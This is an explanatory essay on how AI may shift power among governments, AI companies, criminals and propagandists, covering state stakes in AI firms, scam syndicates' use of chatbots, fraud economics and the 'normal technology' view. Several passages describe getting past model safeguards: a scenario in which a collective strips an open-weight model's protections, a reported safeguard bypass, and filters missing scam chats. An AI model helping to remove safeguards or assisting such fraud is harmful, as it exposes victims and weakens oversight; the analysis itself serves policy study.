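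The Chinese Communist Party controls AI companies mostly without owning them. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials can require firms to register their models, decide who gets computing power, choose whose products state enterprises buy, and pass instructions through party channels. Beijing therefore has little need to seize the companies. Seizure could also weaken their research, because the best researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time on reports to officials. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy, which suggests that the party recognises this risk.

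Alex Pentland of MIT, commenting on Walt's essay for the Boston Global Forum, called the choice between states and technology a false one. He wrote that China could not govern so completely without its strength in technology. If he is right, even the most controlling state relies on its companies.

### Why Bremmer changed his mind

In 2021 Bremmer sorted technology companies into those that want open world markets, those that serve their home state, and "techno-utopian" ones whose founders hope to replace the state. He imagined three futures, one for each type prevailing. By 2025 he thought none of them had arrived. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) describes a world split between China, where the state controls the companies, and the United States, where the companies increasingly shape the state.

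He gives several reasons for the change. Tariffs, export controls and rivalry between the United States and China hurt companies that relied on open markets, such as Apple and Tesla, and helped those close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military. Social networks grew with little government help, but companies working on AI, rockets or biotechnology need the state's backing to expand. Finally, some founders who had once hoped to escape government decided to take control of it.

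Bremmer calls the result a "leveraged buyout", a deal in which the buyer pays a small part of the price and borrows the rest against the business being bought. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. He then ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body with access to systems across the federal government.

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer warns that nobody can check the combined power of government and tech companies, which he calls a "hybrid Leviathan". American companies would be "shielded by the state but not accountable to it", because foreign governments that fined them would risk retaliation from Washington, and regulators at home would answer to people with money in the companies they regulate. He argues that the American and Chinese systems are becoming alike in practice,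 since both put control ahead of consent.

Musk left the government weeks after the essay appeared and soon quarrelled with Trump in public. Bremmer had written that the partnership might fray, so this doesn't refute him, but it does count against the word "buyout", because the president could end the arrangement and the supposed owner could not. Bremmer's other worry still applies. DOGE pushed out tens of thousands of civil servants, and a government that has lost its own experts may have to hire companies to do their work.

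### How the merging happens

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object to treating states and AI companies as opponents in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. They sort dealings between the two into four kinds, since each side can strengthen or weaken the other. In these terms, a merger happens when each side strengthens the other at the same time. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) explains the motive by noting that companies pursue profit for their shareholders, but governments need them for growth and for their geopolitical aims. At least five channels connect governments and companies.

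Share ownership is the most visible link between governments and companies. The US government had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is its stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which it bought for $8.9 billion using support it had already promised the company. This stake gives officials little formal control, since Intel's filing describes it as passive, with no board seat or right to information, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government has more formal power over US Steel, where a single "golden share" lets it veto some company decisions. A co-writer of *Soft Nationalization*, a study of how Washington could control AI companies,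 also distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it.

Procurement makes governments and AI companies depend on each other even without a change in ownership. Once analysts and officers use a company's models every day, the government cannot easily stop using them, and the company cannot easily do without the government's business. The Cairo Review's article predicts that leading AI companies will end up resembling arms makers, with private owners, staff who have security clearances and an obligation to serve the government first in a crisis. During its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Segal, Anthropic's model was supporting American operations in Iran at the time.

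Subsidies matter mainly because they give companies access to things that money alone cannot buy quickly. Singh and Reuel list priority for chips and electricity, public computing centres and protection from competition law. This support also gives the state leverage, because it can threaten to cut a company off from the grid. Subsidies can also lead to state ownership. In India, the government supplies domestic AI companies with computing power and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that the state may ask for part of anything valuable that public computing power helps create.

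People also move between government and companies, or work for both. Musk kept his companies while running DOGE, and a Senate report estimated his gains from the arrangement at $2.37 billion, not counting possible new contracts. Bremmer warned that government data might have gone into the models of Musk's AI company, xAI, but offered no evidence. The government can also influence who runs a company, which may make a seat on its board unnecessary. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before announcing the government's stake in the company, and CBS News describes the White House as instrumental in Jensen Huang's return as head of the chip designer Nvidia in November 2026.

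Governments can restrict AI products on security grounds, though no law settles who has the final say. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud business, an Anthropic supplier, had reportedly alerted officials, so a private company played a part in a government decision against its own customer. An executive order in June had offered companies a voluntary arrangement in which the government sees new models 30 days before release. The Cairo Review's article reports that several executives now believe the government expects them to take part.

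### The 2026 debate on nationalisation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the word "nationalisation" into ordinary politics. Futurism reported that in March 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that companies that destroyed office jobs while refusing to help the military would be nationalised. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

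By June the argument had turned to public stakes in AI companies. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, called for the government to take half of each big AI company and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund. Days later Trump told reporters that public stakes could become a "partnership with the American public", according to *Automatic for the people?* by the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, but Anthropic stayed out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Altman then suggested that all the leading companies give the government 5%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) discusses this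 plan alongside Amodei's proposal to tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income.

| Proposed by | What the public would get | Say over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Half the shares | Board seats |
| Sam Altman | 5% of the shares | No board seats |
| Dario Amodei | Tax revenue, paid out as a basic income | None through ownership |
| S. Yash Kalash | Small stakes in a separate public fund | Votes capped or suspended |
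| Spencer Ackerman | Whole companies, without compensation | Complete |

Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, proposes the strongest government action. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls the matter a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that this is less far-fetched than it was because AI companies now own land, power turbines and vast numbers of computers, which makes them more like the heavy industries that governments have directed before. Still, the state can seize chips more easily than it can keep the researchers who know how to use them.

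R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that small government stakes in AI companies and outright seizure both rest on the same mistaken belief, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby raised a narrower worry, that a public stake in OpenAI would make the government the company's "chief salesperson" and help it stay afloat.

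Kalash describes a conflict of interest in which the state would be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. Suppose the government owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a competition case would cut the company's value by a fifth. The government would lose $10 billion on paper, a small sum next to federal spending of roughly $7 trillion a year. At Sanders's figure of 50%, it would lose $100 billion. A larger stake gives officials more control over the company and more reason to go easy on it. With a small stake, the more likely problem is political, because a president who has praised an investment will not want it to fail.

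Governments are still unlikely to seize AI companies outright without a crisis. The Cairo Review's article names four events that could make seizure more likely: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, armed forces coming to rely on frontier models for work such as cyber operations and targeting, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

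### Telling control from merger

Government shareholdings, contracts and early access to new models are consistent with either view, so they do little to show which is right. A government that controls its companies would keep imposing losses on them when their interests conflict with its own, even on companies it partly owns. A government that had merged with them would begin to spare them, for example by bringing competition cases mostly against companies without allies in government, rescuing favoured companies that ran out of money, and retaliating when foreign regulators fined them.

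The evidence is mixed so far. The restriction on Fable 5 looks like government control, while the help for Huang looks more like the government merging with a company. Nvidia may be a clearer test, because Trump is reportedly considering a government stake in it while Congress investigates whether its chips reached China illegally. If the government bought a stake and then relaxed its export rules against the advice of its own security officials, that would be good evidence for Bremmer's view. If it tightened the rules instead, that would support Walt's.

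Compliance alone proves nothing either way, since a company that helped to write an order will happily obey it.

### Who could hold a merged power to account

Aschenbrenner trusted the state with superintelligence because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. Those checks work best when the people applying them gain nothing from the outcome, and Kalash proposes rules to preserve that independence. A public fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, would hold any government shares in AI companies and have little or no vote. Contracts would go to open tender, and regulators and courts would keep their full powers over the companies. The difficulty is that the rules would restrain the same officials who would have to adopt them.

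Foreign customers have some influence. Segal thinks that politicising the relationship between Washington and its AI companies would make other countries trust American technology less and adopt it more slowly. Bremmer is more pessimistic. He argues that Europe has few technology giants of its own and that most advanced economies will have little choice but to follow the American model.

That leaves legislatures as a possible check. In 2008 Congress authorised the government to buy into failing banks, but it has not approved any part of the recent strategy of buying shares, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute. Some Democrats have already asked for documents on several of the deals. Their party won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and DeHaven expects it to investigate the stakes in 2027. Committees can demand records and testimony, and Congress can refuse to fund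 new purchases. To force the government to sell the shares it already has, Congress would need the president to sign a law or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

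## The view that AI will empower criminals, terrorists and propagandists

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, expects AI to strengthen people whom neither companies nor governments control. In the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he and the writer Michael Bhaskar begin their argument with cost. An aircraft carrier or a nuclear power station takes so much money and organisation that only governments and a rich elite could ever have one. AI gets cheaper every month, so they expect it to reach almost everyone, "billionaires and street hustlers" alike.

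Bhaskar and Suleyman think AI will spread the ability to act, as the web spread information. They use the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that achieve goals on their own. Their proposed test is whether a system can make a million dollars on the internet without help, and it does not require the money to be made honestly. Suleyman wrote in *How the AI revolution will reshape the world* (2023) that AI gives the same boost to a start-up, an insurgent movement and "a lone wolf with an ax to grind".

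In PoliticsHome's *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, Suleyman wrote that the falling cost of power threatens the foundations of the nation state. Citizens accept a government's authority partly because it keeps them safe, and they have less reason to accept it if any gang can shut down a hospital. The book warns that governments could end up choosing between mass surveillance and an eventual catastrophe. To avoid both, it proposes "containment", ten layers of control that run from safety features inside the models to international treaties.

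In *The Coming Wave*, a review for an American military journal, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) found that Suleyman relies on the nation state to contain technologies that, by his own account, no single state can contain, and concluded that containment has to be international. Suleyman's argument is also incomplete, because police and banks get the cheaper tools too, so states weaken only if attackers gain more than defenders do.

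### What a small group gains

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of trained hackers, rather than of badly defended targets, has limited the number of cyberattacks. Skilled people are scarce in crime because anyone able to break into a company's network can usually earn a good living legally. An AI system that coaches a beginner through an attack, or carries it out alone, removes that limit.

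Amodei makes the same point about terrorism. Few people who want to kill thousands have the discipline and training to do it, and he fears that AI will give the ability to people without the training. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that a "disturbed loner" would rise to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. He cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, as an example of what such people might do more easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as most worried about biology, because it could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against.

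Aum Shinrikyo is an awkward example, though, because the cult had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attack killed far fewer people than it might have. Knowledge was only part of what it needed. Murphy and Stone point out that making a bioweapon takes a laboratory, while a laptop is enough for a cyberattack. AI should therefore help hackers and fraudsters sooner than it helps poisoners.

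Fraud shows most clearly how AI can multiply one person's work. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. Crime syndicates in South-East Asia hold such workers in guarded compounds, where the workers spend weeks befriending strangers by text message before steering them into fake cryptocurrency investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust, largely by copying from scripts.

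Language models suit this work. All 34 insiders whom the team asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or for a rough draft in the voice of an upper-class professional. It also let them write fluent Arabic, Portuguese or Italian without knowing the language, so countries whose languages few foreigners speak are less protected than before. A few groups were testing whether one worker could keep up conversations with several victims at once.

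Victims who grow suspicious often ask for a video call. Syndicates now respond with a short call in which software replaces the worker's face with the one in the profile pictures. A familiar voice or face used to be good evidence of who was calling. People who can no longer rely on it have to check another way, such as by calling back on a number they already have.

AI may also hide an attacker's identity. Murphy and Stone explain that investigators trace hackers through reused code, the hours they work and the way they name files. An AI system can write new code for every attack and run at all hours, and it need not contain any information identifying its operator.

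The compounds had not replaced their workers, however. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, and that syndicates left the last stage, taking the money, to their most skilled people. AI is likely to get cheaper, but syndicates may still want skilled people for the last stage, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

### How a failing fraud becomes profitable

Under Murphy and Stone's rule, an attacker goes ahead if the expected return exceeds the cost. AI can change whether an attack meets this condition without making it succeed more often. In the invented example below, a fraud succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and takes $2,000 from each victim.

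| | Before AI | After a hundredfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $0.01 |
| Attempts per victim | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per victim | $10,000 | $100 |
| Money taken per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit per victim | −$8,000 | $1,900 |

The fraud breaks even at 20 cents per attempt. At one cent, it would be profitable even if each victim had only a little more than $100 to lose, so poorer people would become worth robbing. The same reasoning applies to small organisations. Murphy and Stone argue that many "trailing-edge organizations", firms with old software and few security staff, have escaped attack only because nobody found them worth the trouble. In Britain, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

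The cost can fall a hundredfold only if every part of it falls, and AI mainly makes labour cheaper. Suppose 30 cents of the original dollar paid for phone numbers and accounts. Even with free labour, each victim would then cost $3,000 to find, and the fraud would still lose $1,000. Some scammers in the interviews set up their profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100, which language models don't make cheaper. Phone companies and social networks can therefore do a lot to prevent fraud by making accounts expensive to obtain.

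Filters help too, but they have to be very good. If a filter stopped 90% of the attempts in the example, the fraud would still earn $1,000 per victim, and at 95% it would break even. At 99%, the criminal would again lose $8,000 per victim, because the hundredfold fall in successes would cancel the hundredfold fall in cost.

### When the advantage passes to defenders

People who expect AI to favour attackers often say that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counters that an attacker usually has to take several steps and can be caught at each one. Neither point shows which side gains when both improve at once.

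Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked this out for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let a system contain *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If each side searches at random, the defender misses a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of whatever the attacker finds. The expected number of zero days is therefore:

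*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

For a system with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because when each side finds only a few, they rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds half, further improvement helps the defender, who misses fewer of the flaws the attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where enlarging both armies eventually leaves no gap in the defensive line.

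The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, including with AI coding assistants. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

The reversal also depends on the defender making the effort to find flaws. If the attacker finds 90 flaws while the defender still finds only 10, the attacker has 81 zero days. Finding a flaw also doesn't help unless people install the patch. Microsoft had published a patch two months before the 2017 WannaCry attack, which still hit hundreds of thousands of computers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point to countries whose defenders cannot get the best models because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export rules.

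Even willing defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that operators of critical systems hesitate to use AI tools whose reliability nobody can certify, while attackers have no such worry. But in the live contests between AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), attack and defence were about equally successful, even when defenders had to keep their systems running.

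This reasoning applies only partly to other crimes. A software patch can't stop fraud that exploits loneliness, although delays on large bank payments would protect some victims. In biology, defenders may have to identify a new disease and then make and distribute a vaccine while people are already falling ill. A reversal is therefore plausible in software, less certain in fraud, and doubtful in biology.

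### "Decentralised mayhem"

The syndicates in the interviews used ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could in principle close their accounts. But safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of the scam conversations, because the messages look friendly and harmless. A developer cannot cut off a group that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. The Centre for Future Generations built one of its scenario endings, "Decentralised mayhem", on this fact.

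In the story, a fictional American company called OmniAI releases an open-weight model in late 2027 that can find obscure software flaws. The company is nervous, so it withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protections against retraining. Volunteers soon write their own agent software. In December a research collective breaks the protections without making the model less capable, and uncensored versions spread online. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few do.

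Professional hackers expand their operations, and lone attackers get tools they never had. The attacks are often unsophisticated, but there are so many that shops, delivery networks and town councils fall victim to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Disinformation spreads at the same time. Major powers often tolerate attacks on their rivals.

This ending belongs to the centre's "Plateau" scenario, in which AI progress slows down, so the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It requires a breach that does not reduce the model's performance and victims who ignored a warning. In the story, states respond late. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of very large models, and the EU's cybersecurity agency becomes a police force with emergency powers. The ban does not affect copies already online, and whether governments should restrict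 such models earlier is a separate dispute.

In this story, closed AI companies profit from the chaos. By mid-2028 they are selling defensive models to small firms that cannot survive without them, and the firms resent paying for protection against a danger the industry created. Crime makes the public more dependent on a few large companies, which connects the two dangers that The Millennium Project described.

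### The panel convened for the United Nations

Glenn has taken his warnings about crime and terrorism to the UN. In 2024, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former assembly presidents that can advise the assembly but cannot commit it to anything, asked for a panel of experts on AGI. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), Glenn chaired the panel, whose members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel released its report in May 2025.

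Two of the panel's six warnings mention non-state groups. One is that AGI could help "malicious non-state actors" build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is about attacks on infrastructure in a world without national deterrence or international coordination. Glenn repeated the warning about infrastructure attacks in his 2026 essay. The council had asked the panel to concentrate on AGI, which did not yet exist, so these warnings are forecasts and rest little on what criminals do with today's chatbots.

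The panel asked for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, with four proposals on its agenda, as dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, sets out:

- A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments early.
- An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
- A framework convention would set levels of risk, with stricter rules for higher levels, and "red lines" that developers may not cross.
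- A study would examine whether the UN could run an agency for AGI, somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

Glenn (2026) concedes that AGI would be much harder to govern than nuclear material, since "Uranium cannot re-write its own atomic code". Most of these measures apply to developers, so they could stop a dangerous model from getting out, but a crime group with a stolen or downloaded copy would ignore certification rules. Glenn therefore wants national licensing in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet.

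Progress has been slow. Glenn reported in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the council, that in May 2026 supporters were still looking for member states to request the special session. The UN's new scientific panel on AI had no working group on AGI. Bengio, who leads the panel, told Glenn that its members worried much more about current harms, inequality and concentrated power, and that ordinary academics, as well as people with ties to industry, resisted considering more hypothetical risks.

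### Crime, corruption and propaganda as a loop

Glenn's scenario implies a loop in which criminals buy protection from officials, and propaganda hides the deal by discrediting the journalists and prosecutors who notice it. The state loses honest officials and public trust, so it responds weakly and crime becomes even more profitable.

Parts of this already exist. Gressel and colleagues found that managers of the scam compounds secure protection from local authorities. *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), an assessment of organised crime by Europol, the EU police agency, links criminal profits to spreading corruption and finds that criminal networks are increasingly entangled with hostile campaigns from abroad. Europol's director said that some cyberattacks now seek both profit and destabilisation and increasingly align with states, according to Fortune (2025).

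AI could weaken or strengthen the connection between crime and corruption. A compound with dormitories and hundreds of captives is hard to hide, so its managers need the local police on their side. A fraud run on rented servers is much easier to hide. Gressel and colleagues list protection from raids among the syndicates' reasons to automate. Criminals might therefore earn more and bribe fewer policemen, though they would still want contacts in the banks that launder their money.

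Bribed officials can protect criminals only where they have authority. A police chief in Myanmar can prevent a raid there but cannot stop an American bank from freezing an account. Corruption protects international crime well only where governments do not help one another, so the loop works best in the fragmented world order that Glenn describes.

The role of propaganda is the least certain, and it would be small if AI-written propaganda changes few minds. Most criminals prefer to avoid attention, and a noisy campaign attracts it. A corrupt politician has more use for propaganda. Once people know how convincing fake recordings have become, a minister can dismiss a genuine recording of a bribe as a forgery. This works only if investigators have no other evidence, such as bank records or a witness.

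The claim that weakened states cannot respond assumes that they weaken faster than they learn to respond. In "Decentralised mayhem", governments end the crisis with more power over the internet than they had before. A captured government is a different case, because it may have enough police but choose not to use them.

Even if every connection holds, the loop need not run out of control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each $1 of bribes protects $3 of criminal income and that criminals spend a fifth of that income on new bribes. Each dollar then leads to 60 cents of further bribes, then 36 cents, and the effect fades. It would grow without limit only if criminals spent more than a third of the protected income on bribes, or if each dollar protected more than $5. If AI makes fraud cheaper and that fraud needs no protection, neither number changes. The fraud would add money from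 outside the loop, and corruption would settle at a higher level without growing until the country collapsed.

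## The view that institutions will adapt

Warnings about AI companies and about criminals who use AI share the assumption that whoever gets better AI will soon get more power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this leaves out most of the steps in between. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They deny being sceptics about AI. By "normal" they mean that people and organisations still decide how the technology spreads and can keep control of it.

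### From invention to everyday use

Kapoor and Narayanan separate *invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, from *innovation*, the making of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives a measure for every stage and the factors that slow it.

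| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time, and users worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

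Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and find new ways to train and organise workers.

AI's development and adoption slow further where mistakes can kill people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could collect experience on real roads. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in real use it missed two thirds of cases.

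ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and people often cite this as evidence that AI is spreading fast. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that trying a product is different from changing how one works. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. OpenAI has since made such models much easier to access.

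If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a 30-month research lead gives a company less of an advantage than it seems to. To gain power over a government, the company would have to get its products into ministries, banks and armies, and its rivals could catch up while purchasing departments decided what to buy.

This argument is weakest for an AI company's use of its own systems, because the company can adopt them without asking a regulator or a cautious customer. Forethought's coup scenarios begin with such use. Their later steps depend on automated weapons, and Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

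### Resilience instead of control

Slow adoption of AI does not protect against criminals, who do not have to go through procurement. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models.

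Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. An attacker might collect facts from an employee's social media pages, ask a model for a persuasive email, trick the employee into giving away a password, and use it to enter the company's network. Like the scam messages that safety filters missed, the request for an email looks harmless by itself, and a model that refused it would also refuse honest marketers. They would rather stop the attack later, with email filters, safer browsers and trained staff. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

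They also think nonproliferation would fail. Nuclear inspectors can monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best. Relying on a few licensed models would also make the world fragile, because a flaw in one model would affect everyone who used it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Licensing would also reduce the number of companies in the market, so a policy meant to stop criminals could increase the corporate power that The Millennium Project also fears.

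Defenders get the same tools as attackers. For years, anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that find flaws on a scale no person can match by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have mostly helped defenders, who had more money and easier access to the systems they were testing. A bank, for example, can test its own network openly and hire specialists to help, while a thief has to break in before he can examine it.

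This view fits banks better than schools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are at real risk, and that the early internet went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not their view of the dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI is abnormal because it develops risky abilities that its makers do not foresee. This does not fully answer Kapoor and Narayanan, because resilience is meant for unforeseen harms. Timing is a bigger problem for them. If the public gets a dangerous ability four months after the leading companies do, and a hospital needs 16 months to strengthen its systems, the hospital is exposed for a year. Slow adoption may be good for workers,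 but it leaves institutions like this hospital at risk.

Governments would have to pay for much of this defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little, and they partly blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points. Their argument therefore shows only that institutions *could* adapt.

### What holds criminals back

Another argument for calm is that skill was never the main limit on organised crime. Fraudsters have to find victims, take their money and make it look legal, and the slowest stage limits their income. In a hypothetical case, a gang can deceive 1,000 people a month, but its launderers can handle the money of only 200. If AI lets the gang deceive 10,000, its usable income stays the same. In the Millennium Project's worst scenario, organised crime is 15% of the world economy. At the economy's current size, criminals would take in more than $15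 trillion a year and have to hide a large part of it.

Recruitment and trust also limit how much gangs can grow. A new recruit may be an informer, and a criminal whose partner cheats him cannot go to court, so gangs rely on relatives, old friends and people they can threaten.

AI loosens these limits, however. A gang that replaces 50 recruits with software has 50 fewer people who might talk to the police. Forethought worries about the same change in armies, where nobody would be left to refuse an order. The need to launder money is harder to automate away. Software can invent invoices and run the paperwork of shell companies, but the money still has to pass through banks, exchanges or businesses that a government can inspect. This is probably the strongest of the three limits, though it depends on governments being honest and helping one another.

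None of this applies to someone who isn't trying to make money. A terrorist who wants to poison a city has no profits to launder and may not need recruits.

### What holds propagandists back

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal were overblown. They said false stories were already abundant and cheap to produce, and most people saw few of them. Those who read many usually sought them out because the stories fitted what they already believed. On this view, AI does not give propaganda the attention and willing readers it lacks.

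Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the title of their 2024 essay on 78 election deepfakes that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". In September 2025 they wrote that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

The argument depends on how people find what they read. For example, a social network might carry 10,000 posts a day, 200 of them propaganda, and show each user 100. If AI multiplied the propaganda by 100, it would make up 20,000 of 29,800 posts. A user who sees only posts from chosen friends and newspapers would notice no change, but a user shown posts at random would go from seeing about 2 pieces of propaganda a day to about 67. Real networks fall between these cases, so the effect depends heavily on how they rank posts and how well they remove fake accounts.

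Chatbots are a harder case for this view because people come to them with questions, so a company that slanted its chatbot's answers would already have its users' attention. This is why Hadshar worries about biased AI advisers. The demand argument is therefore better at explaining why a troll farm would struggle than why an AI company would. Experiments on persuasion can test whether such influence changes many minds.

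### Why power might stay spread out

Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning, but her profile for 80,000 Hours also explains why it might not happen. The abilities that matter most, such as persuasion and AI research, may have a fairly low ceiling, in which case a leader's advantage would stop growing. The cost of entering the market might also fall. Companies have relied on enormous training runs to improve models, but they can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. If most progress came this way, more firms could compete at the frontier, though they would still need chips.

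Other reasons are political. Many people would lose from such concentration, and in countries like the United States they have institutions through which they can resist it. Competition might keep giving ordinary customers better models, which would narrow the gap between them and the powerful. AI might also help governments find out what citizens want and help citizens see what governments do.

Most of the political reasons for optimism depend on the technical ones. Regulators and rivals can restrain a company whose lead is small, but if one company got far ahead, competition would stop helping customers, and officials might not understand what they were supposed to regulate.

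In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan are also sceptical of that view, but they worry about corporate power, and more so than about a machine escaping control. In his slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". In a July 2026 essay, he and Akash Kapur warned that businesses could become locked in to their AI suppliers. Such lock-in resembles the dependence in "Silicon blackmail" and could arise without an intelligence explosion.

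### What would show this view to be wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because their claim is about how slowly AI abilities change society. This makes the view hard to refute, since almost any advance in AI is compatible with it. But they name one event, recursive self-improvement (the process behind an intelligence explosion), that would make them more likely to be wrong. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to limit what the systems can do.

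Their 2025 essay also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes them and much else in the essay, beginning with the claim that AI will spread slowly. It argues that evolution never selected people for winning forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they were comparing AI with people who have computers and training, whose abilities improve along with their tools. If AI beat such teams clearly and repeatedly, their claim about human ability would be wrong, but their argument about slow adoption would still stand.

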